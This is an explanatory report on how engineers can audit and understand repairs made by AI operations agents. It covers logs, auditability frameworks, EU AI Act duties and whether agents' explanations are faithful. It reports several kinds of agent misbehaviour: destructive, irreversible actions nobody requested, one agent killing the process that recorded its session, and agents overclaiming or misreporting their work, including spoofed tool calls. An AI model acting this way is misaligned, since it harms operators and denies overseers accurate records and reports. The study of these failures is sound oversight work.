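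Across all the runs, solved or not, one of the two models flagged 65 unsafe actions. It classified all of them as unnecessary for the task and 75% as irreversible. The most common were overwriting files (19 cases), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). In one solved run, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

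These actions are hard to find afterwards. In 97% of the flagged cases, the agent did not acknowledge any risk, so its written reasoning would not alert a reader. A keyword search would have missed 77% of these cases. One agent killed the process that was recording its session, and the task still counted as solved.

### Trial and error

In trial and error, the agent makes a change based on a plausible but wrong guess, sees no improvement and changes something else. Any failed change it doesn't reverse stays in the system, like the 10-second timeout in the checkout example.

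Clark and colleagues found that agents tend to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault. In one problem, a shop's frontend lacked an environment variable, a setting that a program receives from its surroundings. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the frontend in any run. Stratus settled on another program's low memory limit and raised it, which did not fix the fault. If a later attempt had succeeded, an engineer looking at the system could not easily have told that the raised limit was unnecessary.

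Sometimes an agent mentions the real cause but settles on another. In one problem, a program crashed because someone had set an invalid database password, but the agents often blamed a lack of memory. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause but returned to the memory explanation. A trace like that includes the correct cause, but the agent's conclusion leads the reader away from it.

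Tian and colleagues describe two SRE-Marathon runs with the same type of fault, a deployment that specified a bad version of a packaged program. The correct fix in both was a rollback. Keep-agent, which uses fixed rules to group alerts and a language model to plan repairs, went straight to the rollback. Claude Code identified the affected service but tried other changes first.

| | Keep-agent | Claude Code |
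|---|---|---|
| Application | Online Boutique | Astronomy Shop |
| Attempts before the rollback | None | Two configuration changes that did not help, and a patch that the safety rules rejected |
| Time of the rollback | Minute 65, three minutes after the fault began | Minute 52 |
| Outcome | The service recovered by minute 70 and stayed healthy | The rollback came too late to take effect before the test removed the fault at minute 54 |

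The history of Keep-agent's repair fits on one line. After Claude Code's rollback, an engineer would also have to find out whether the two configuration changes were still in place and whether anything now depended on them. Tian and colleagues don't say what happened to those changes. The two runs used different agents and applications, so they illustrate the problem but can't show how often it happens.

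Failed attempts can also make it harder to undo a fault. The rollback tool in SRE-Marathon returns a deployment to its previous revision. Kubernetes creates a new revision each time someone changes the settings of the programs in a deployment, so after one failed attempt that changes these settings, the previous revision is the one with the original fault. Someone who wants to restore the last working version has to go back further and needs to know how far.

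Unsuccessful actions were common in SRE-Marathon. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, took 46 actions when running on Kimi K2.5, and 44 of them involved faults that it never repaired. For another agent, OpenSRE, 28 of 30 actions did. Some of these actions may have made no lasting change, since restarting a program does not alter its configuration. Tian and colleagues did not count how many changes persisted.

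Mistakes are also common in successful work. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, 343 of the roughly 1,150 solved runs contained at least one flagged mistake. The share was 44% in software engineering and 23% in terminal work, which is closer to operations. Mistakes also tended to cluster. In terminal work, a step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. An engineer who finds one mistaken change should probably look for others nearby.

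The number of repair attempts is only a rough guide to how many changes remain in the system. Stratus, for example, can undo a failed attempt before trying again, so four attempts might leave only one change.

### Changing only the running system

An agent may restore the service by editing the live settings but not the declared configuration, as in version B of the checkout repair.

Engineers were changing systems without updating the files that declare their infrastructure long before agents were. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) draws on interviews with a major cloud provider, whose engineers bypass these files during emergencies and while debugging. The system drifts from the files when nobody copies the changes back into them. The team that maintains the files may not know when or why a change happened, and may struggle to tell a temporary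 addition from one it should keep. *RIVA* (2026) adds that automatic scaling can also cause drift, and that the differences accumulate over time.

In SREGym, an agent can pass the repair test without changing the files that originally set up the application, because the test examines the live system. Agents change that system with kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line tool. The write command Stratus used most, at 39% to 41% of the total, edits live objects in place. Claude Code and Codex most often used a command that restarts deployments.

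Agents in SRE-Marathon can roll back a faulty version or correct its source code, and Tian and colleagues give the same credit for a rollback as for a corrected patch. A rollback takes the faulty version out of service but leaves the defect in the source code, so the next release can bring the defect back unless someone corrects it.

Neither benchmark reports how many repairs would survive a fresh deployment, so it remains unclear how often agents' repairs cause drift.

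### Shortened context and handovers

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. During a long investigation, the logs, commands and reasoning can approach that limit. Many agents then use context compaction, in which a model summarises the work so far and the agent continues from the summary.

According to *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), compaction starts when the history reaches a set fraction of the model's limit. If the limit were 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and the fraction 0.8, the agent would compact at 160,000 tokens. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that the model doesn't receive whatever the summary omits in later steps, and that an agent may compact its context many times in one session.

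A summary of a repair could leave out the reason for an action. For example, it might include the fact that the agent raised a memory limit but omit that it did so only as a test. If the agent later writes the incident report from that summary, it will present the higher limit as part of the repair, even if a stored trace still contains the full reasoning.

Measurements so far cover the loss of instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that, of three rules, an average of about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Saving the full context to a file did not consistently improve on the ordinary summary. The paper also notes that a summary can lose the reasoning behind earlier decisions, but its figures don't show how often this happens.

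Some evidence suggests that memory is a minor problem. Rahman and colleagues attributed only 1.2% of 6,967 mistakes to memory and context, and none to an overly crude summary. However, their software and terminal runs averaged about 30 steps, so many may never have needed compaction. The researchers also counted mistakes in doing the task, but an agent can finish a task correctly after losing the reasons for its earlier steps.

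Agents can also lose the reasons for their actions between sessions. SRE-Marathon starts a new session about every two minutes, and each agent's designers decide what carries over. Codex resumes its earlier conversation. Claude Code starts afresh but can read its own notes. ReAct keeps only the alert history and the incidents it has opened. If ReAct changes a setting and doesn't record why in the incident, its next session can't access the reason.

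Handovers between sub-agents create the same risk. In Malik's system at Azure, for example, one agent plans the response and another carries it out. An agent that receives only a plan can record what it did, but not why the planner rejected the alternatives.

A handover can also fail altogether. Tian and colleagues built an agent, ORBIT, that delegates source code changes to a sub-agent. When ORBIT ran on the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the sub-agent never submitted a patch. An engineer who saw only that ORBIT had handed a repair to the sub-agent could easily assume that the sub-agent had made it. None of these studies measured how often reasons disappear in a handover, so that part of the explanation is an inference.

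### Many changes close together

When several faults occur at once, an agent may change several services within minutes. Some alerts then clear, and engineers may not know which change was responsible.

In SRE-Marathon, which is deliberately severe, an average of about six faults were active at once, with peaks of 10 or 11. In the three test applications, 39%, 76% and 47% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault. Suppose an agent restarts one of a shop's services and rolls back another, and the shop recovers a minute later. Either action could have fixed it, or both may have been necessary. The fault may also have ended for another reason, such as a colleague's deployment.

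Tian and colleagues know exactly when each fault in their benchmark began and ended, but they still have to assume that the agent's action caused the recovery. They credit a repair when the agent acts on any service that the fault could affect and the symptoms then stay away. Several of the credited repairs involved an action on a service other than the faulty one. Some of these may have been real repairs and others coincidences. Engineers in production have less information to judge by, because they have no list of the true faults.

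The amount of reporting can make the changes harder to find. As faults accumulated, ReAct's calls to its reporting tool rose from 3.9 to 35.5 per session, and ORBIT's rose from 13.3 to 152.2. No agent averaged more than 5.3 calls per session to the tools that change the system. Anyone following along would have had to pick out a handful of changes among dozens of updates every two minutes. The benchmark uses these reports for scoring, so a commercial product might show people far fewer.

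Having many faults active at once may also lead to more failed repair attempts. In shorter runs, where each fault stayed active until the end, ReAct repaired half of the faults when there were five and 18% when there were ten. With ten faults, the most common outcome was that ReAct acted on a fault but did not repair it (56% of faults). Each figure comes from only six runs, but the results suggest that busy periods produce more changes that engineers later have to sort out.

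## What logs and audit records can and cannot show

An engineer who inherits an agent's repair usually starts with a log of the commands it ran. For version A of the checkout repair, that log might have three lines:

| Time | Command |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | Restart checkout |
| 14:07 | Set request timeout to 10 seconds |
| 14:13 | Set replicas to 12 |

She can work out most of what changed from these lines, although the log gives the new timeout without the old one. She can't tell why checkout recovered. The timing suggests, correctly, that the extra replicas fixed it, but nothing in the log links them to database connections. She also can't tell what she can safely remove. The last two commands look equally important, but reversing one would make little difference, while reversing the other would bring the outage back. The log also doesn't show the value of 20 connections in the declared configuration.

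### Building a useful record

The record should show who acted. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, agents at Google must have identities separate from any person's so that engineers can attribute every action to a particular agent. The record should also show whose authority the agent acted under, which can change during a repair. Google's control software for production changes lowers a request from L3 to L2 if the risk looks too high, so one command may run on the agent's own authority and the next on an engineer's. The same software fills in parameters and turns the agent's request into a concrete plan, so a full record would keep both the request and the command that ran.

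Google also requires agents to log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons for choosing an action and their confidence. Those stated reasons may not be the real ones, so the raw observations are worth keeping too. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data returned. An auditor would know the call took place but could not reconstruct it.

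For each change, engineers need a record of the state before and after, in both the running system and the declared configuration. Google insists that any system an agent uses support a dry run, which predicts the effect of a change without making it. Saving that prediction with the actual result would let engineers see where the agent's expectations were wrong.

Failed attempts and approvals can change the meaning of the actions a log records. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent rewrote it, or that a person approved the second version. Without a record of those steps, nobody can tell whether the agent followed the policy or found a way around it.

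When Google's agent can't find a cause, it hands the incident over to a person and posts its whole investigation history on the incident page. A successful repair also needs a handover, to whoever runs the next deployment.

For version A, such a record might contain the following:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor and authority | Checkout repair agent, acting alone under the policy for minor incidents |
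| Observations | Requests timing out, all 120 database connections in use |
| State before | Running system and files both at 6 replicas × 20 connections, timeout 2 seconds |
| Attempts and results | Restart: no change. Longer timeout: slight improvement. Twelve replicas: recovery |
| Agent's stated reason | Demand has outgrown six replicas |
| State after | Running system at 12 × 20, timeout 10 seconds, 200 of 240 connections in use. Files unchanged |
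| Approvals | None required |
| Handover | Alert cleared, no follow-up assigned |

The agent's stated reason is wrong, but an engineer can correct it from the observations. She can see that checkout ran out of connections at 120 and now uses 200, so going back to six replicas with 20 connections each would cause another outage. She has to work that out herself, because the log contains only past events and she needs to predict what would happen if she removed something.

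### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues derive their five dimensions from the verdict an auditor should be able to reach. That verdict covers the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and how well protected the evidence is. Each part requires its own kind of evidence, so each is a separate dimension.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
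|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of required details available for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases in the record, including retries and approvals; amount missing |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent comply? | Share of policies the auditor can decide from the record; delay between a violation and its discovery |
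| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility; average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Strength of protection against alteration; time needed to verify it |

Coverage and fidelity, the two measures of action recoverability, can differ widely. Suppose an auditor requires six details for each change: the command, its arguments, the time, the actor, the previous value and the result. The three-line log includes all three of version A's changes, so it scores 100% for coverage, but it records only the first three details of each, so it scores 50% for fidelity.

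An auditor checking a policy may find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record is insufficient to tell. If the shop requires an agent to get approval before running more than ten replicas, but the command log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the increase to 12 was allowed. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the policy is undecidable however many events the log contains. Adding one field can therefore be more useful than logging thousands of extra events.

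A missing entry is also ambiguous. If the record contains no approval, nobody may have given one, or the software may have failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking when each phase starts and ends, but they regard this as an open problem.

The paper defines a run as auditable if it meets a minimum level on the main measures for all five dimensions. Each organisation sets its own levels, and the paper gives no guidance on how high they should be. The definition covers only rules that software can check mechanically, such as whether an approval came before an action.

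That restriction matters for maintenance. If the agent in version B had permission to restore the connection limit and recorded the change perfectly, an auditor would correctly find that the agent had complied, even though the next deployment would undo the repair.

### How auditable current systems are

Nian and colleagues claim that for most deployed agent systems, nobody can confidently establish what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. Their evidence is indirect. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, of which 269 were critical and about 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. A system with such weaknesses is less likely to keep trustworthy records, but the scan did not examine the records. They also compared earlier research on evaluating, controlling and auditing AI, and found no approach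 that covered all five dimensions of the comparison and only two that protected records against tampering.

Tests of Aegis suggest that keeping better records need not slow an agent much. Aegis is a program that checks each tool call before it runs and can allow the call, block it or refer it to a person. For every call, it saves the full arguments, output, time and policy decision in a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

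Aegis records which agent made a call but not the whole chain of delegation behind it. In a system like Malik's, such a record could show which agent carried out a repair but not which one planned it.

Nian and colleagues also tested what auditors can recover when the logs are gone. Their method hides statistical signals in the text agents generate, so an auditor can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. With all agent names removed, its agent-level accuracy was about 22% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The method might help with a disputed report, but it would not recover a lost configuration change, which leaves no generated text to analyse.

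The researchers built all three tools themselves and have not yet fully audited a deployed system. They did not examine any commercial products, some of which may keep better records internally.

They propose that developers publish an Auditability Card, a short disclosure that covers six points:

1. Which relevant actions does the system record?
2. Which phases of its work does the record cover?
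3. Which policies can software check from the record?
4. How much of the chain of responsibility is available?
5. What protects the record from modification?
6. What happens if logs are missing or detached from the system?

According to its sample card, Aegis has only a partial chain of responsibility and no built-in way to recover from missing logs. A card like this would help a company compare operations agents before buying one, but it leaves out whether anyone can understand the record, which matters to the engineers who inherit the repairs. Nian and colleagues considered making interpretability a separate dimension but decided that the fidelity measure largely captures it.

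### Complete, tamper-resistant and comprehensible records

A record can be complete, tamper-resistant or comprehensible without having the other two qualities. A complete record contains every relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it. A tamper-resistant record makes later changes difficult or at least detectable. A comprehensible record lets the responsible engineers find and interpret what they need in the time they have.

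Nian and colleagues grade a record's tamper resistance from 0 to 3. At level 0, someone can change an entry without detection. Level 1 prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries. At level 2, each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so if someone alters an entry, the hash in the next one no longer matches. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it.

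Signatures and hashes protect an entry only once the system has written it. If the agent in version A wrongly writes that demand has outgrown six replicas, a signature preserves the mistake. A signature also cannot supply entries that never reached the log. When an agent kills the process that records its session, as one did in the study by Rahman and colleagues, hashes protect only the entries already in the log.

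Completeness can make a record harder to understand. An engineer could read version A's three changes in a few seconds if they were listed at the top of the record, but might never find them among several hundred read commands. The fidelity measure would give both records the same score, so it does not capture interpretability as well as Nian and colleagues suggest.

A large incident can produce more records than investigators can read themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the three outside investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to cover. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable".

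### Evidence that nobody used

Even a short record is useless if nobody acts on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for unused evidence in 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer research questions, supplied 88 of the runs, and another collection, MAD, supplied seven. All the tasks were question answering or programming in isolated test environments, so none involved repairing a live service.

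Anthropic's Claude, a language model, labelled the runs. A separate instance read each run in full and filled in 38 fields, following a written protocol of about four pages. It identified the earliest mistake that led to the failure, then checked whether anything in the run before the failure contradicted that mistake. Every label that refers to a step gives the step's location, so a reader can check the label.

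The accuracy of Claude's labels is uncertain because no person labelled the same runs under the same protocol. For the Who&When runs, the researchers compared the location of each mistake with existing human labels, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. Perfect agreement was unlikely because the human labels mark the decisive mistake, while Claude was looking for the earliest one.

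In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In 41 of those, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. These two groups make up 88% of the 68 runs. In one run from the second group, an agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

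Wang and colleagues included only failures in the 88% figure, so it isn't the overall rate at which agents ignore contradicting evidence. An agent that notices the evidence and corrects itself will often succeed, which would exclude it from the count. The figure shows that storing evidence achieves nothing until a person or program reads it and acts on it. The readers in this study were agents, so the results can't show how well engineers would have done with the same traces.

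An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually another attempt or a new plan, but no response fully removed the mistake. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. The agent in version A does much the same.

Finding the original mistake can require reading most of a trace. In the Who&When runs, the mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run later. Wang and colleagues also left out seven traces of more than 200,000 characters because they thought neither a person nor a model reads that much in one pass. Evidence is presumably even easier to miss in traces that long.

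They also found a fault that the human labels had obscured. In 26 of 58 runs by one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human labelers blamed a different agent in 21 of those 25 runs. Those agents may well have made mistakes earlier, but anyone who relied on the labels would not learn where the final answer came from. A simple search of the raw text found the crash.

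Wang and colleagues judge that an independent reviewer could have caught the mistake in 74% of the runs by reading evidence the working agents had not used. They have not rerun the tasks with such a reviewer, so its actual success rate is unknown.

### Record-keeping and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs and human oversight for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. It doesn't specify whether a high-risk operations agent would have to record previous values or failed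 attempts.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI share, because they miss the unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight that cause many serious failures. This is one interpretation of Article 12, whose wording also allows narrower ones.

The oversight duty comes closer to requiring legibility. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. An engineer can't safely reverse version A's repair from a bare command log, so such a log would probably fall short if Article 14 applied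 to the agent.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them and to keep the logs for at least six months. Some repairs will last longer than that. If nobody deploys a service for eight months, a direct change to its settings may outlast the log that explains it.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the package entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital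 Omnibus on AI has been published*.

An operations agent would most likely count as high-risk if it was intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which refers to guidelines still in draft, gives the example of software that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. It excludes software that manages trouble tickets, optimises a network or predicts its load, because such software has no direct safety function. Most operations agents do work of this excluded kind, even when a failure would be expensive.

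Agents that work on electricity grids are harder to classify. The Commission excludes a tool that only warns grid operators of likely outages, partly because it doesn't act by itself and the grid can run safely without it. But the Commission includes software that detects anomalies to support decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown. An agent that changed those functions without approval would be difficult to exclude on the grounds used for the warning tool. The agent that repairs the online shop's checkout has no such safety function, so the Act's high-risk rules would not require the shop to keep more than the three-line log.

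## Whether an agent's explanation matches what it did

Engineers who can't understand a log will probably turn to the agent's own explanation. An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the action, even if those reasons are wrong about the system. If the agent in version A of the checkout repair doubled the replicas because it had wrongly concluded that demand was rising, and wrote that down, its explanation is faithful.

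Many agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before each step. In version A this might read "Demand has outgrown six replicas." After finishing the work, the agent writes a report for the engineers, which might read "Fixed the connection shortage." The language model generated both texts, but a calculation inside the model determined the action, and that calculation may have depended on something neither text mentions. For example, the model's training data may have included many incidents in which extra replicas cleared the alert.

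The two invented sentences also give different causes. If an agent noticed the connection figures only after checkout recovered, its report could describe the fault better than its reasoning did, but the report would misstate why the agent acted.

### Changing an input

Researchers test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by changing something in its input that should matter. If the change alters the action but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out a cause. An engineer could test an agent's explanation that it doubled the replicas because demand was rising by replaying the incident on a copy of the system, with traffic figures that show falling demand. If the agent still doubled the replicas, demand was probably not the reason. She would need several replays, because a model may respond differently to identical input, and these would be hard to run during an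 outage.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added biases to multiple-choice questions. Some prompts suggested a wrong answer, and others contained worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). Accuracy across 13 tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations gave plausible reasons for the biased answers and almost never mentioned the bias.

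Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on models that reason at length before answering. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, then looked at the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

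During an incident, the hint might be a colleague's message that checkout "probably just needs more capacity". An agent could follow that suggestion and write a capacity analysis that never mentions the message. The engineers would then mistake the analysis for a second, independent opinion.

Both experiments used test questions, and developers have since replaced the models, so the percentages can't be carried over to today's operations agents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem, where an explanation omits what drove an answer, from overclaiming, where an agent misreports what it did.

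### Comparing a report with the log

Overclaiming is easier to test because the evidence is often already in the log. A checker splits the report into claims and looks for a record that supports each one. Suppose the agent in version A reported: "Fixed the connection shortage by scaling checkout to 12 replicas. The service is healthy and needs no further action."

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
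| Scaled checkout to 12 replicas | The command at 14:13 | Supported |
| Fixed the connection shortage | Available connections rose from 120 to 240, but no command changed the limit of 20 per replica | Overstated, because the shortage has ended but the faulty setting remains |
| The service is healthy | The alert has cleared, with 200 of 240 connections in use | Supported for the running system at that moment |
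| Needs no further action | The declared configuration still has 6 replicas with 20 connections each | False, because the next deployment will bring the outage back |

Most engineers would take "fixed" to mean that the limit was back at 40. The command log casts doubt on that, but only the declared configuration disproves the last claim. The agent's report also leaves out the restart and the longer timeout. Someone who only checks the claims one by one would miss these omissions, because the agent made no false statement about either.

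This test can't reveal why the agent acted, and it requires a log that the agent could not alter. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack showed clear evidence of spoofed tool calls.

### How often agents misreport their work

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files and reports how it scoped the review. One task, reviewing Terraform configuration, is close to operations work. They ran twelve models up to 20 times on each task. A file counted as reached if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. Another language model then compared the agent's report with the list of files it had and had not reached.

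| Outcome | Runs | Share of 1,140 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reached every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and didn't disclose it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Even under this lenient rule, agents missed at least one file in about two-thirds of the runs. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, because the agent either claimed to have covered everything or did not mention the missed files. All the files fitted within each model's reading limit, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

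The false claims hid missed defects. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that reached every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

In a separate experiment with six models, requiring the agent to use sub-agents improved coverage. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. An operations agent that gathers findings from several sub-agents could also fail to disclose what it hadn't checked.

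These rates are probably higher than they would be for simple repairs. The researchers chose large collections with scattered defects partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 agent reports from ordinary development work. The reports came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents. The researchers called a claim unfaithful if it was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported, whatever the agent's reasons. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and two or more in 100.

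They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user that all the security findings would now appear. The user interface still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default had no effect. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check referred to an older version and the new one had not yet started. Both agents had made real edits, which a log would have shown as successful.

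The sample of 339 mistakes includes only those that users noticed, so less visible kinds may be underrepresented. The sessions also came from public projects, and companies that run large services may have stricter review.

Correcting a misleading report took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent time. These figures exclude the time people spent thinking and checking between messages. They also cover only mistakes that someone caught, and an engineer might not discover a false report about checkout until the next outage.

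Users also complain that agents misreport their work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies failures that users described, counts 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent misreported its actions and 213 (3.2%) in which it misreported the state of its environment. A false report about the environment would mislead an engineer who needs to know what state a repair left the system in.

### What reports leave out

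*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied omissions in the same public collection. On average, a report referred to only 9.4% of the actions in its session. Many of these omissions are unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Most engineers would not want a report that listed every read command. But when the researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log, the model scored about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

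They also tested whether reports drift towards what the agent had planned to do. Their index compares the sequence of steps in the report (R) with those in the plan (P) and the log (L):

index = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

C is the length of the longest series of steps that two records share in the same order, divided by the number of steps in the report. A positive index means the report resembles the plan more than the log.

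Suppose an agent plans to read the deployment history, edit a configuration file and run a check. It reads the history, then runs three commands on the live system without editing the file. Its report describes the original plan. All three reported steps match the plan, so C(R, P) is 1. Only two of them, a read followed by a command, match the log, so C(R, L) is 2/3. The index is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

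Across 2,327 sessions, the median index was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. If the same is true of repairs, the report will be a poorer guide to what happened when the repair involved trial and error like that in version A. However, the measure is crude because it sorts every step into one of six types, so restarting a service and changing a timeout on the command line could count as the same step.

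### Checking reports automatically

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a tool that uses GPT-6 Astra and their categories of misreporting to check each claim in a report against the record of the work. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when they simply asked the same model to find any, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Some of the false alarms occurred because it required too much evidence. In one case, an agent reported that an installation had created a file. FaithDetector rejected the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards, although the installation would normally create it.

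Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had less success with a different model and method. In a sample of 99 claims, their model marked 67% as supported by the log, while a person marked only 36%. One agent had reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Automated checks can work, but a company should compare them with human judgements on its own incidents before relying on them.

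### Convincing explanations of the wrong cause

A report may describe every action correctly and still give the wrong cause. *Causely* (2026), a study of the diagnostic tool of the same name, describes a case where Codex looked for the root cause of an incident that did not exist. It found connection errors in the checkout logs and traced them to the restart of a product-catalogue program 74 minutes earlier. The errors were real but old, and no fault was active. An engineer who checked the log for each quoted error would have found them all.

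Agents can also drop uncertainty when they pass findings to each other. In a case Yang and colleagues describe, a sub-agent suggested that one component of an audio program might not be receiving sound. The final report presented this as the established cause of the silence, although nobody had ruled out the other components. Unsupported causes made up 25 of the 339 claims (7.4%). Version A could have the same problem if a diagnostic agent wrote "possibly higher demand" and the agent reporting the repair left out "possibly".

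Some agents fill gaps in their evidence by inventing a cause. *Beyond Fault Localization* found that overconfident models sometimes named causes outside the set the test had defined. In a case from *Cloud-OpsBench*, the agent correctly diagnosed a mismatch between two settings that Kubernetes uses to route requests, but it had never directly verified the mismatch.

### Whether visible reasoning makes decisions auditable

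Papapanagiotou and colleagues claim that every autonomous decision at Google becomes "fully auditable" when engineers can see an agent's chain of thought as it works and a control system stores a trace of its actions. A complete trace can establish what the agent changed, but the chain of thought supplies only the agent's stated reason, which may omit what influenced the model, as the experiments with hints showed. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

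Google also tests its agents every night on recent incidents. A language model grades the agent's reasoning and choice of tools against reference records of how to handle each incident. Fixed rules separately check whether the final action was exactly right, down to the program and version. The language model could not detect a case where an agent wrote the reasoning an expert would expect but something else determined its action.

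The same gap affects other tests that use a language model as a judge. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several judges. One checks whether actions follow the stated plan, and another checks whether earlier results support each step. On traces from research agents, the judges found 95% of 281 errors that people had labelled, compared with at most 55% for a single general judge. Such judges might well detect that the agent in version A blamed rising demand when its own traffic figures were flat, but they could not establish that its belief about demand led it to add replicas.

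Google's claim is therefore too strong. Its records may let an auditor reconstruct every action and compare it with the agent's stated reason, but they can't guarantee that the stated reason is the real one.

Engineers can arguably use an agent's reasoning without trusting it. If the agent says "demand has outgrown six replicas", an engineer can open the traffic graph, see that demand is flat and look for another cause. Even muddled reasoning may contain a lead, as in the SREGym run where the agent kept mentioning the password command but blamed a lack of memory. Flaws in the reasoning can also be a warning sign. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) found that fixating on an early idea and choosing evidence arbitrarily both strongly predicted a wrong diagnosis.

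The reply is stronger when the explanation points to its evidence. Google's tool for adding context to alerts links each finding to the source data. Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) go further in *JustDiag!*, where the system keeps a running record of the evidence, competing hypotheses, contradictions and next checks. They tested it on 66 real incidents and scored the quality of the process separately from the final answer. With such a record for version A, an engineer could see whether the agent had considered the reduced connection limit.

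Engineers can follow up only on what the agent's written reasoning mentions. If a colleague's message swayed the agent but the reasoning never refers to it, reading the reasoning won't lead engineers to the message. Engineers also have to check what the reasoning does mention, and they may be less likely to do so if it is persuasive.

### Training models to give answers others can check

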